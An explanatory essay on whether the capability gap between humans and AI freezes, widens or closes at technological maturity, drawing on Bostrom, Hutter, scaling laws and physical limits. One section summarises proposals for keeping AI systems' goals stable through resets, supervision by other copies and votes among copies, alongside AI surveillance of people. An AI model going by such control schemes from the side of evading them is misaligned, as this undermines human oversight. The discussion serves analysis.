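# Whether the capability gap between humans and AI freezes, widens or closes at technological maturity

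## What technological maturity and the capability gap mean

Technological maturity is a hypothetical state in which a civilisation has developed nearly every capability that physics and its resources allow. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI systems already outperform people at some tasks and keep improving. If that improvement ends, AI systems might then stay ahead of humans by a fixed margin, pull further ahead, or lose their lead as humans catch up. The outcome affects whether humans and AI systems could live for long under the same laws, property rights and treaties.

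### The definition

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* calls a civilisation technologically mature when its capabilities bring both economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level it could feasibly reach. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, as quoted in a reader's review on Goodreads, defines maturity by control over nature alone, at a level "close to the maximum that could be achieved in the fullness of time". Under either definition, a mature civilisation could still make small improvements, because it need only be close to the limit.

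It could also keep growing in size. Engineers who have perfected the solar panel can still build more of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* assumes that any remaining scientific discoveries would require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter. At that stage, a bigger apparatus might still achieve something that a better-designed one could not.

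Both definitions apply to a civilisation as a whole, so a civilisation could count as mature even if most of its members had none of the relevant capabilities. Maturity alone would therefore not determine how capability is divided between humans and AI systems. Capabilities that exist may also go unused. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) stresses that the uses of a capability depend on law, culture, individual choice, chance and the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's page for *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes human nature as becoming "entirely malleable" at maturity. That would make better human minds possible, but people could still decline them.

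### What the idea assumes, and who doubts it

The main reason to expect such a state is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that as instruments and general understanding improve, a technology that nobody funded becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort suffices, or someone reaches the same capability by another route. On this view, funding and fashion change the order of discovery but not the final set of capabilities. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reads the conjecture as denying that technology is path-dependent in the long run.

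Bostrom grants that the conjecture could be false, since some technology might be consistent with physics but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Such a technology would have to be an enormously complex system, intolerant of error, that engineers could neither reach by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. He notes that a long chain of feasible steps would not put a technology permanently out of reach, because it only takes time.

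People might also never develop a technology that they could develop. Sandberg's survey of bans gives some possible examples. Most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning, and the ban appears to have held, in his view because so few people want the technology. Nobody has developed militarily useful weather control in the decades since a 1977 convention prohibited it. However, these cases cover only decades, while the conjecture covers all of future history, and Sandberg found no watertight ban. He also sees a reason to hope the conjecture is false, because some possible technologies could end the world and a civilisation that develops them all may not survive for long.

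No civilisation could literally do everything possible. Sandberg points out that intelligent life can reach only finite resources, because the universe is expanding, and has only finite time, because protons probably decay. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He calls this objection uninteresting. He cares about whether an advanced civilisation has all the significant capabilities, or could acquire a missing one if it wanted to.

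Recognising maturity would be harder than defining it, because the definition compares what a civilisation can do with a maximum that nobody observes. A long pause in discovery would be equally consistent with maturity and with being stuck below the limit, which Bostrom treats as a separate scenario and calls a plateau. As one tool, he recommends Eric Drexler's "theoretical applied science", which uses known physical laws and computer simulation to study machines that nobody can yet build. Researchers could use it to show that some capability is still missing, and so that maturity has not arrived. They could not rule out a capability that no one has thought of, though physical limits on computation and energy would give them a partial check.

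Calum Chace, a writer on AI, doubts that technological development has an end. He writes that every time people solved a challenge in the past, several new ones appeared, and he strongly suspects that this will continue, though he concedes that the past is an unreliable guide. This is a stronger argument against a world without problems than against a limit to technology, because new problems can keep appearing after technology has reached its limit.

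In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that even massive control over the physical environment, which he grants for the sake of argument, would not end competition. Only one contestant can come first, and people who want control over one another cannot all have it. Energy would also stay scarce, because even descendants who captured 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light would have a finite amount. His central argument is that once a single lineage of self-copying AI systems reproduces faster than it dies off, its numbers grow exponentially, and everyone else must compete with it for resources, including those who have no interest in reproducing. Schwitzgebel does not predict that the competition will be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation, but he guesses that a future without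 competition would be unstable. If he is right, a capability gap would still matter at maturity, because the parties would still have something to compete for.

### Capability, power, resources and leverage

Capability is how well a party achieves goals across many tasks, given its design and the resources it runs on. The capability gap is the difference in capability between humans and AI systems. Capability is easily confused with power, which is the ability to get one's way against opposition. A brilliant general in a prison cell is still capable but has almost no power. Power depends on capability, but also on resources such as land, energy, computers and money, and on position, such as holding an office or controlling a trade route.

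Leverage is what a party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do, if the two fail to agree. A farmer whose field carries the only road to a mine has leverage over the mining company even if its staff surpass him in every skill. Workers have leverage because their employer needs their work, and this kind of leverage would disappear first. Bostrom describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in his review of *Deep Utopia* that AI in such a society could do almost anything better than people could, even the things they do for their own enrichment. A strike would then achieve nothing, but people might still own land or computers, hold a legal veto, or be able to do damage, and such leverage can outlast a large deficit in skill.

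Whether a gap widens or narrows also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose that on some scale humans score 10 and AI systems 100, and that later humans score 100 and AI systems 500. The ratio has fallen from ten to five, but the difference has risen from 90 points to 400. The ratio matters if two parties divide a harvest in proportion to what each contributes, while a human's ability to follow what an AI system is doing may depend more on the difference. A ratio also requires a scale with a true zero, and no agreed scale of that kind exists for general capability.

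### Design and resources

A simple model, which is this report's own and comes from none of the works cited, puts the three outcomes side by side. It makes capability depend on the quality of a party's design and on its resources:

capability = q × R^a

Here q is the quality of the design, R is the compute, energy and matter that the party can put to work, and a is a number for how much extra resources help. If a is 1, doubling the resources doubles capability. If a is 0.5, doubling capability takes four times the resources. If a is 0, more resources add nothing, a condition called saturation. At technological maturity the best available q stops rising. The gap between AI systems and humans, stated as a ratio, is then

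(q of AI ÷ q of humans) × (R of AI ÷ R of humans)^a

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They start with an AI design ten times as good as the human one and AI systems that hold a hundred times as many resources as humans.

| Outcome | AI-to-human design ratio | AI-to-human resource ratio | a | AI-to-human capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes: humans keep the inferior design and extra resources have stopped helping | stays at 10 | 100, later 10,000 | 0 | stays at 10 |
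| Widens: resources keep helping and AI systems hold ever more of them | stays at 10 | 100, later 10,000 | 0.5 | 100, later 1,000 |
| Closes: humans gain the same design and equal resources | 10, later 1 | 100, later 1 | 0.5 | 100, later 1 |
| Closes in part: humans gain the same design only | 10, later 1 | stays at 100 | 0.5 | 100, later 10 |

The last row matters for any hope of reaching parity through enhancement or uploading (running a detailed model of a particular person's brain on a computer). A better design is enough for parity only if more resources no longer help. Otherwise humans also need a comparable share of the resources. Without saturation, the gap can still hold steady as a ratio if each side keeps the same share of a growing total, but the absolute difference keeps rising.

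For the gap to freeze, each design must also have its own capability ceiling. If every design had the same ceiling, humans with enough resources could reach it too, and the gap would close.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, splits AI progress in roughly this way. It multiplies gains in hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, so a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more computers. The paper leaves open how effective compute turns into capability, an uncertainty close to the one about a. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute brings exponential growth in capability, but if returns diminish steeply enough, it brings only linear gains.

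MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measure the research effort of AI systems by how capable each model is and how many "AI researchers" are running. They expect developers to put extra compute into more copies, smarter models or longer reasoning, whichever is most productive. They also note that in some fields exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, despite only modest differences in brain size and years of education. If the same is true of AI, a small difference in design could produce a very large difference in results.

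The model is crude, because it uses a single q even though one design may excel at chess and fail at plumbing, and the value of a probably varies from task to task. R covers only the resources that a party can use in its own thinking and acting. A person with an ordinary brain who buys a data centre does not think any faster. She can run AI systems there to work for her, which increases her power and leverage but not her own capability.

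### The Elo scale

Capability gaps can be measured precisely in competitive games. The Elo scale, devised for chess, gives each player a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average scores against each other, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-difference/400))

The difference is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If a player rated 2,000 meets one rated 1,600, the difference is 400, so the power of ten is 10^(-1), or 0.1, and her expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, she should score about 91 points and her opponent about 9.

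The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a match between players rated 3,400 and 3,000 has the same forecast. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at a difference of 400 and 100 to 1 at 800. The first 400 points of advantage raise the stronger player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.91, but the next 400 raise it only to 0.99. A gap in ratings can therefore keep widening while results hardly change.

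### AI in late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems had overtaken most people in parts of mathematics and software engineering, as they had in chess decades earlier. Genewein and colleagues list a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. They also cite the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Some of this work has yet to be checked, and OpenAI, which produced the manuscripts, said that those without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. Technological maturity is still a long way off, and the clearest sign is that AI designs are improving fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient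 each year, with some estimates near six times; at maturity that factor would be close to one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they met limits such as power supply, and that algorithms could become a further 1,000 times as efficient. Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond human level might be unable to cure ageing or upload a brain. However, a long way to go in technology may not mean many years, since MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

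## The case that the gap freezes at a ceiling

The argument for a frozen gap begins with the claim that intelligence has an upper bound. AI systems improve until they come close to that bound and then have almost no room left to improve. People who do not alter their brains stay roughly where evolution left them. The gap then stops changing, and if the bound lies far above human level, humans remain far behind permanently. In the model above, this is the case where q has stopped rising for AI systems and a is zero.

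Published work supports most parts of this argument, although nobody appears to have defended it as a whole. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, defined a measure of intelligence that has a maximum. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter argued that competition would push digital minds towards that maximum, and that a human brain's capacity "is bounded and cannot explode". Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, and that diminishing returns or hard limits on compute might determine where it stops. None of them concludes that the remaining gap would be permanent. The closest support for permanence is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years, but they write about institutions and values, not capability.

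### A measure with a maximum

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or a job: anything that responds to an agent's actions with new observations and a reward. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the definition into a score:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

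π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces μ. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, so a program that excels at chess and fails at everything else gets a low score.

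An agent called AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible weighted-average score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and it gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. AIXI can still lose to a specialist such as a chess program, because the program has the rules built in and AIXI has to learn them.

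Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider every program that might be generating its observations. Some programs run forever without producing a result, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. Approximations can improve with more computing time, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for only linear gains in intelligence. The intelligence score is also hard to compute. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning a computer can approach an agent's true score but cannot in general calculate it exactly.

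A gap can freeze, for practical purposes, even if no AI system reaches the maximum score, because systems gain less and less as they approach it. Suppose that the maximum is 1, humans score 0.2, and AI systems improve from 0.9 to 0.99. The ratio of AI to human scores rises only from 4.5 to 4.95, and it can never pass 5. But the maximum exists largely because of how Legg and Hutter built their scale. Hutter points out that one could also measure intelligence as 1/(1 - score), which ranks agents in the same order but has no maximum. On that scale humans score 1.25 and AI systems improve from 10 to 100, so the ratio rises from 8 to 80. He finds the original scale more plausible, because an extra 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement wherever on the scale it occurs. But he suggests that among agents near the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives or holds power.

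Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify giving simple environments more weight in the scale. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal. With other weights, a different agent could rank highest. Genewein's team, which includes Legg and Hutter, acknowledges another objection, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in the actual world.

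*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if intelligences can be ranked along a single line. A single ceiling requires the same assumption. Without it, each ability might have its own ceiling, and the gap could freeze in arithmetic while it kept widening in scientific research. Even under Legg and Hutter's measure, the ceiling is only the highest average score across environments. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent can learn to act optimally in every computable environment, however long it learns. Agents that meet a weaker standard exist in some cases, but no computer could run them.

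### Limits from physics and logic

Physical limits do not depend on a choice of scale. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh listed a fundamental physical bound among the reasons machines might not become much smarter than people. Genewein and colleagues review the known limits, starting with those on computation.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) gives the cost of erasing a bit as k_B × T × ln 2 joules, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At 300 kelvins, slightly above room temperature, the calculation is:

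energy per bit = 1.38 × 10^(-23) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10^(-21) joules

erasures per second = 20 ÷ (2.87 × 10^(-21)) ≈ 7 × 10^21

Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) a second. If each operation requires erasing one bit, the limit is 700,000 to 7 million times higher than the brain's rate. An ordinary processor erases many bits per operation, and if it erased 100, the limit would be 7,000 to 70,000 times higher. In either case, physics would allow a computer to do thousands of times the brain's work on the same power. The true margin could be larger, because the principle covers only irreversible steps, and a computer that never discarded information could in theory avoid this minimum energy use.

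Other limits on computation are even more remote. Bremermann's limit caps the speed at which a given mass can compute. According to the preprint *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026), a related result, the Margolus–Levitin theorem, allows about 10^51 operations per second per kilogram, and brains and chips are many orders of magnitude below that. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain, the cap is between 10^42 and 10^43 bits.

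All of these limits apply per joule, per kilogram or per region of space. They restrict a machine of a given size, but a civilisation can still double its total by building a second one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring intelligence by how much a system learns, and how much control it gains, for each joule it uses. Two systems could both reach the best possible efficiency while one had a million times as much energy as the other, so the gap between them would freeze only at saturation.

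The speed of light limits a single mind more directly. Light takes nearly half a second to cross a computer the size of Jupiter, so parts on opposite sides could exchange a question and answer only about once a second. By comparison, the fastest nerve signals cross a human brain in a few milliseconds. A planet-sized mind could do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but it could not think quickly as a unit.

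Some limits come from the world an AI system acts in. Many biological and social processes are too complex to simulate precisely, so researchers have to run experiments on them in real time. A trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, whether a human or an AI designs it. Construction takes time, energy and materials. Measurements have finite precision, which limits what anyone can predict or control.

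Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives stronger support for saturation. A planner that finds the best selection from n items by checking every possible selection must check 2^n of them. Each added item doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Genewein and colleagues caution that such results often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less work.

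Undecidability sets a stricter limit. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, and Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic contains true statements that cannot be proved within it. If human reasoning is itself computable, as Hutter assumes, people face the same barriers as AI systems. Extra intelligence would then bring no advantage on those questions, but this leaves open how large the gap is on all other questions.

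### How far above humans the ceiling lies

Hutter considers whether humans might already be close to the maximum possible intelligence. Behaviour that once looked irrational often makes sense once we know the goal behind it, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. He doubts that humans are near the maximum but cannot rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, which are more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that this series ends near humans, even among possible biological minds.

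The advantages of digital minds that Genewein and colleagues describe also suggest a high ceiling. An AI system can think faster when it gets more compute, hold far more in working memory and move to better hardware. Operators can copy it with everything it has learned, and the copies can pool their experience. Because these advantages grow with compute, Genewein and colleagues expect them to widen the gap, so a freeze would come only after they stopped adding capability.

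A ceiling at that height would leave humans at a fixed but enormous disadvantage. Hutter observes that even minds that had reached it could differ in speed and in the information available to them. A person who made perfect decisions but needed a year for each would compete poorly with an AI system that needed a second. If people stood only slightly below the ceiling, they could record an AI society and study it in slow motion, but Hutter thinks this unlikely.

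A civilisation could also keep advancing after each of its minds reached a ceiling. Hutter imagines a digital society that spends its extra compute on more inhabitants instead of smarter ones. The society can produce more inventions each year, even though each inhabitant's intelligence stays bounded. He is unsure whether the society as a whole becomes more intelligent. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he finds no clear link between the quality of a decision and the number of people who take part in it.

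Genewein and colleagues see more promise in groups of AI systems, because an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee without layers of managers. They leave open whether near-identical copies would gain much from working together. If the copies did, humans as a group could fall further behind AI systems as a group, even after every AI system had reached its individual limit. That gap would freeze only if the number of AI systems stopped growing or the work of coordinating them cancelled the benefit of adding more.

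### Why humans would stay where they are

Biology limits an unaltered brain, but people may alter theirs. Hutter doubts that drugs or genetic engineering could produce explosive growth in intelligence. He allows that a brain with technological additions might keep improving, though he expects the artificial part to dominate until the person becomes "effectively virtual". If enhancement or uploading is possible, it would probably be available at technological maturity. Humans would then remain within the biological limit only if they chose to, someone prohibited the technology, or they could not get access to it.

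A gap that depends on people refusing enhancement could easily fail to last. Some people might refuse for religious reasons, or because they feared becoming someone else. Their refusal would preserve the gap between themselves and AI systems, but even if only one person in a hundred accepted, part of humanity would start to catch up. Each new generation would also face the decision again.

A prohibition would bind everyone, but it would need unusually strong enforcement because enhancement would give a large advantage to anyone who broke the rules. The temptation would be much greater than with human cloning, which few people want.

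Lack of access could last longer, because the people kept out would have no say in it. Whoever owned the necessary computers or medical technology could refuse to share them or charge more than most people could pay. The gap would then last as long as the owners kept control and had a reason to withhold access.

The frozen gap therefore depends on a lasting social order, unless enhancement and uploading turn out to be physically impossible or too weak to matter.

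### How a settled order could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought paper that such an order is feasible once AI can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In their view, an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They mostly set aside how likely this is.

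One argument begins with the reasons past states fell. Foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies favored new values, and soldiers or citizens rebelled. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems need not die of old age, and a loyal automated army would not join a coup. Technological maturity would remove another cause, since no major inventions would remain to upset the order.

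The institution would also have to preserve its aims. It could store entire minds, human or artificial, and consult them about situations its founders never foresaw. Redundant copies would protect these records against random damage. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies fails about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five fails about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in distant places would protect against local disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

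Redundancy would not stop an AI system's goals from shifting as it learned, and the authors are less certain about this part of their case. To limit this, the institution could regularly reset its AI systems to versions it had already tested, have less exposed copies supervise the others, and put important decisions to a vote among many copies. A very cautious institution could also halt research in philosophy and technology, and might ban any AI more capable than its own so that its systems could supervise all the others. In that case, the gap could freeze well below any physical ceiling.

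Enforcement would probably be affordable. In 2022, renting eight graphics processors that together matched or exceeded most estimates of the brain's computation cost about $10 an hour, and prices are expected to keep falling. An institution could therefore assign an AI system to watch each person. This surveillance has been proposed as a way to prevent rebellion, but it could also detect people who were secretly enhancing themselves.

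The authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, which might have greater military power. The argument also assumes that one institution is already dominant and that developers can align AI systems with its aims. Without a dominant institution, rival powers would have a reason to enhance their citizens, and none could stop the others from doing so. Even a dominant institution need not keep humans behind, because it could use the same methods to guarantee everyone a permanent right to enhancement.

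## The case that the gap widens with control of compute and matter

The gap between humans and AI can freeze only if extra resources eventually stop adding capability. Otherwise, it can widen long after designs stop improving. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and fills about 1.3 litres, and access to more resources doesn't change either figure. An AI system has no such fixed limits, so its operators can keep adding machines for as long as they can find energy and matter.

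This view rests on the thesis of resource-proportional capability, which is that capability keeps rising with the compute, energy and matter a party controls, even after designs stop improving. In the model above, the thesis requires only that a stay above zero, not that capability rise in strict proportion to resources. The gap then grows as long as AI systems keep gaining resources and unaltered humans keep thinking with the same brains.

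### Advantages that grow with compute

Genewein and colleagues expect the digital advantages described earlier, such as speed, memory and copying, to grow with compute. Language models can already process several books in a few seconds. Operators could put one AI system through many lifetimes of simulated practice, run thousands of copies of the resulting specialist, and halt them when the job is done. A human expert needs years to pass on part of what she knows. If the AI copies are similar enough, operators can average the changes that experience makes to each one's neural network, so that every copy gains from what the others learned.

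People benefit from faster computers too, because they can collect and process more data. But Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately, because the extra compute goes into their own thinking.

Brains might keep some advantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation, and Genewein and colleagues cite a suggestion by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they take in and give out information so slowly. But an AI system whose resources kept growing would eventually overcome any fixed advantage in design. If a brain's design were 1,000 times as good as an AI system's and a = 0.5, the AI system would match the brain by using a million times as much power. That is 20 megawatts, which a single data centre can draw.

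### The returns curve

How far the gap widens depends almost entirely on how capability scales with resources. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A system that used all of it would have about 2 × 10^25 times the power of a 20-watt brain. The table gives the resulting advantage in capability under four assumptions about this scaling, ignoring any difference in design.

| How capability responds to resources | Advantage from 2 × 10^25 times the power |
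|---|---|
| Logarithmic: every tenfold increase adds the same amount | about 25 equal steps |
| Power law with exponent 0.1 | about 340-fold |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | about 4 trillion-fold |
| Proportional | about 2 × 10^25-fold |

With logarithmic returns, the gap keeps widening, but each further step takes ten times as many stars as the last. If capability grows as resources to the power of 0.1, a civilisation with one star would need about 1,000 stars to become twice as capable. If returns were proportional, the AI system would be so far ahead that no comparison from human experience would help.

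### Returns in games

Games offer the best measurements, because players have Elo ratings and researchers can vary the compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, about 73 per doubling. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, although programming methods improved over the same decades and may explain some of the gain. In Go, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 points.

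Chess programs need so much extra compute because they search through sequences of moves. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead, so each extra move takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Better search methods skip unpromising moves, which reduces the compute needed, but it still grows exponentially with each move.

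*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports a formula from the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, in which the gain in Elo is 143 times the natural logarithm of the speed-up, or about 99 points per doubling. The gain per doubling tends to shrink as engines get stronger, which can look like saturation. In a forum thread titled *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, chess programmers attribute part of the decline to draws, because even a clearly better engine scores little more than half when most games are drawn. Leaving draws out of the calculation made the decline much smaller.

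Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran a more controlled experiment on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of its games.

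Whether such returns count as small depends on the scale. Since 400 Elo points multiply the ratio of expected scores by ten, a steady gain in Elo for each tenfold increase in compute is a power law in playing strength, as Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out after finding the pattern in the games Connect Four and Pentago. The exponent is the Elo gain per tenfold increase divided by 400:

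- chess: 242 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.6
- Hex: 500 ÷ 400 = 1.25

Ten times the compute thus multiplies the ratio of expected scores by about 4 in chess and about 18 in Hex. This weakens an argument in a 2018 blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The post notes that exponential growth in computing and algorithms brought only linear growth in chess ratings over 30 years. It suggests that designing better machines might bring the same diminishing returns, so that machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. The chess figures fit that account if strength is measured by rating, but measured by the odds of winning, strength grew exponentially.

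More compute stops improving results in a game once play is perfect. Jones's best networks reached that point on the 9 by 9 board after less than three hours of training on one graphics card. He also found that the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size. If that rule held far beyond the boards he tested, 2 × 10^25 times the compute would extend perfect play from a 9 by 9 board to roughly 39 by 39. More complicated contests therefore take more compute to saturate. Larger boards also had more room for skill, because each step up in size added about 500 Elo points to the difference between random and perfect play.

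More compute can also stop helping if a developer uses it in only one way. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess program reached a plateau about 400 Elo points below the strongest level used for comparison. More training would probably have added only tens of points. Closing the rest of the gap would probably take changes such as a larger network or deeper search during practice games, which can also require more compute. Better design can also replace hardware. Stockfish's developers report that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. At maturity, engineers would already have found nearly all such improvements, so more hardware would be the main way left to improve.

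Thompson and colleagues found similar patterns in practical work. Ten times the computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree and raised the accuracy of protein-structure predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. In all five fields they studied, linear gains required exponential growth in compute. Performance in these fields also has a ceiling, such as a perfectly accurate forecast.

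### Returns in language models

Language models also improve with compute, following a shallow power law. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, which implies an exponent of about 0.15. If this trend held while compute grew by the ratio of the Sun's power output to a brain's power use, the error rate would halve about 13 times. A system that failed once in 100 attempts would then fail about once in 800,000. No experiment covers more than a small part of that range, and the trend depends on having enough good training data.

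On a test scored out of 100, that improvement would be worth less than one point. It would matter far more for long tasks. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, each with an independent chance of a fatal error. The longest task that the system completes half the time has roughly this many steps:

number of steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate per step

At an error rate of 1%, the system can manage about 69 steps, and at 0.1% about 690. Task length has no upper limit, even though accuracy on each step cannot exceed 100%. The formula is only a rough guide, because real AI systems can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, but it explains how the same system can look almost saturated by one measure and far from saturated by another.

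Fogelson and colleagues prove a general result about such measures. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget who benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a ceiling, under mild conditions, it shrinks to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. With logarithms to base 10, this double logarithm rises by just 1 when compute increases from 10^25 to 10^250 units, and 10^250 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

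The theorem requires the slower party's compute to keep growing, but an unaltered brain's compute does not. On a measure with a ceiling, the gap between such a brain and AI would freeze at the distance between the human score and the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap would keep widening. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that researchers must first decide which measure reflects what people value. A hospital that needs correct diagnoses in routine cases will soon stop noticing the difference between good and better systems, while a company that wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep noticing it.

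Developers can also use more compute while a model is answering, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search during play. Each trained network reached a limit beyond which more search barely helped. According to Genewein and colleagues, current AI systems also plateau fairly quickly when given more time to think. Beyond that point, more compute might help mainly by letting developers run more AI systems together.

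### Growth after maturity

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. Higher investment contributes a factor of only about 2.5, and the rest comes from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. At maturity those hardware and algorithmic gains would have almost stopped, so growth would depend on building more machines and eventually on reaching more matter.

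No civilisation can expand faster than light, so the volume it has reached grows at most with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, another year adds at most about 0.3%. Between year 1,000 and year 1,000,000, resources could grow a billionfold, which would raise capability by nine steps under logarithmic returns or multiply it by about eight under a power law with exponent 0.1. The actual growth would be smaller, because the Milky Way's stars lie in a fairly thin disc, and once the civilisation has spread beyond the disc's thickness, the number of stars it reaches grows only with the square of time. The expansion of the universe limits the total resources within reach, so the widening would eventually end, though perhaps only after billions of years.

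The same limit makes an early lead hard to reverse. If two parties send out probes at the same top speed and one starts ten years later, its probes arrive ten years later everywhere. At technological maturity, the latecomer can no longer overtake by inventing a better engine. Whoever expands first could therefore keep the larger share permanently, unless the parties agree to divide the territory or one takes it from the other by force.

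Adding matter to a single mind would not make it faster indefinitely, because signals take longer to cross a larger mind. A signal needs about 8 hours to cross the orbit of Neptune, so opposite sides of a mind that size would need at least 16 hours for one exchange. A powerful machine must also be large to stay cool. A system that ran on the Sun's whole output would have to radiate all that energy away as heat. At 300 kelvins, each square metre of surface radiates about 460 watts, so the system would need a sphere with a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which light would take nearly half an hour to cross. A civilisation with that much power would do better to run many small, fast minds.

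How much the extra minds add depends on whether they can divide the work. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than 100 times as fast as one. A thousand workers would already be 91 times as fast, so a billion would add little. Other jobs, such as screening chemicals or guarding separate buildings, divide almost perfectly.

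A toy model from Jones shows how having many minds helps in a search for good ideas. Two players each draw as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the other wins two-thirds of the time, which is close to his result for Hex. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. The larger group's best idea is only moderately better, but it beats the smaller group's best 999 times out of 1,000. Extra compute can therefore decide a contest even after it has almost stopped improving the quality of ideas.

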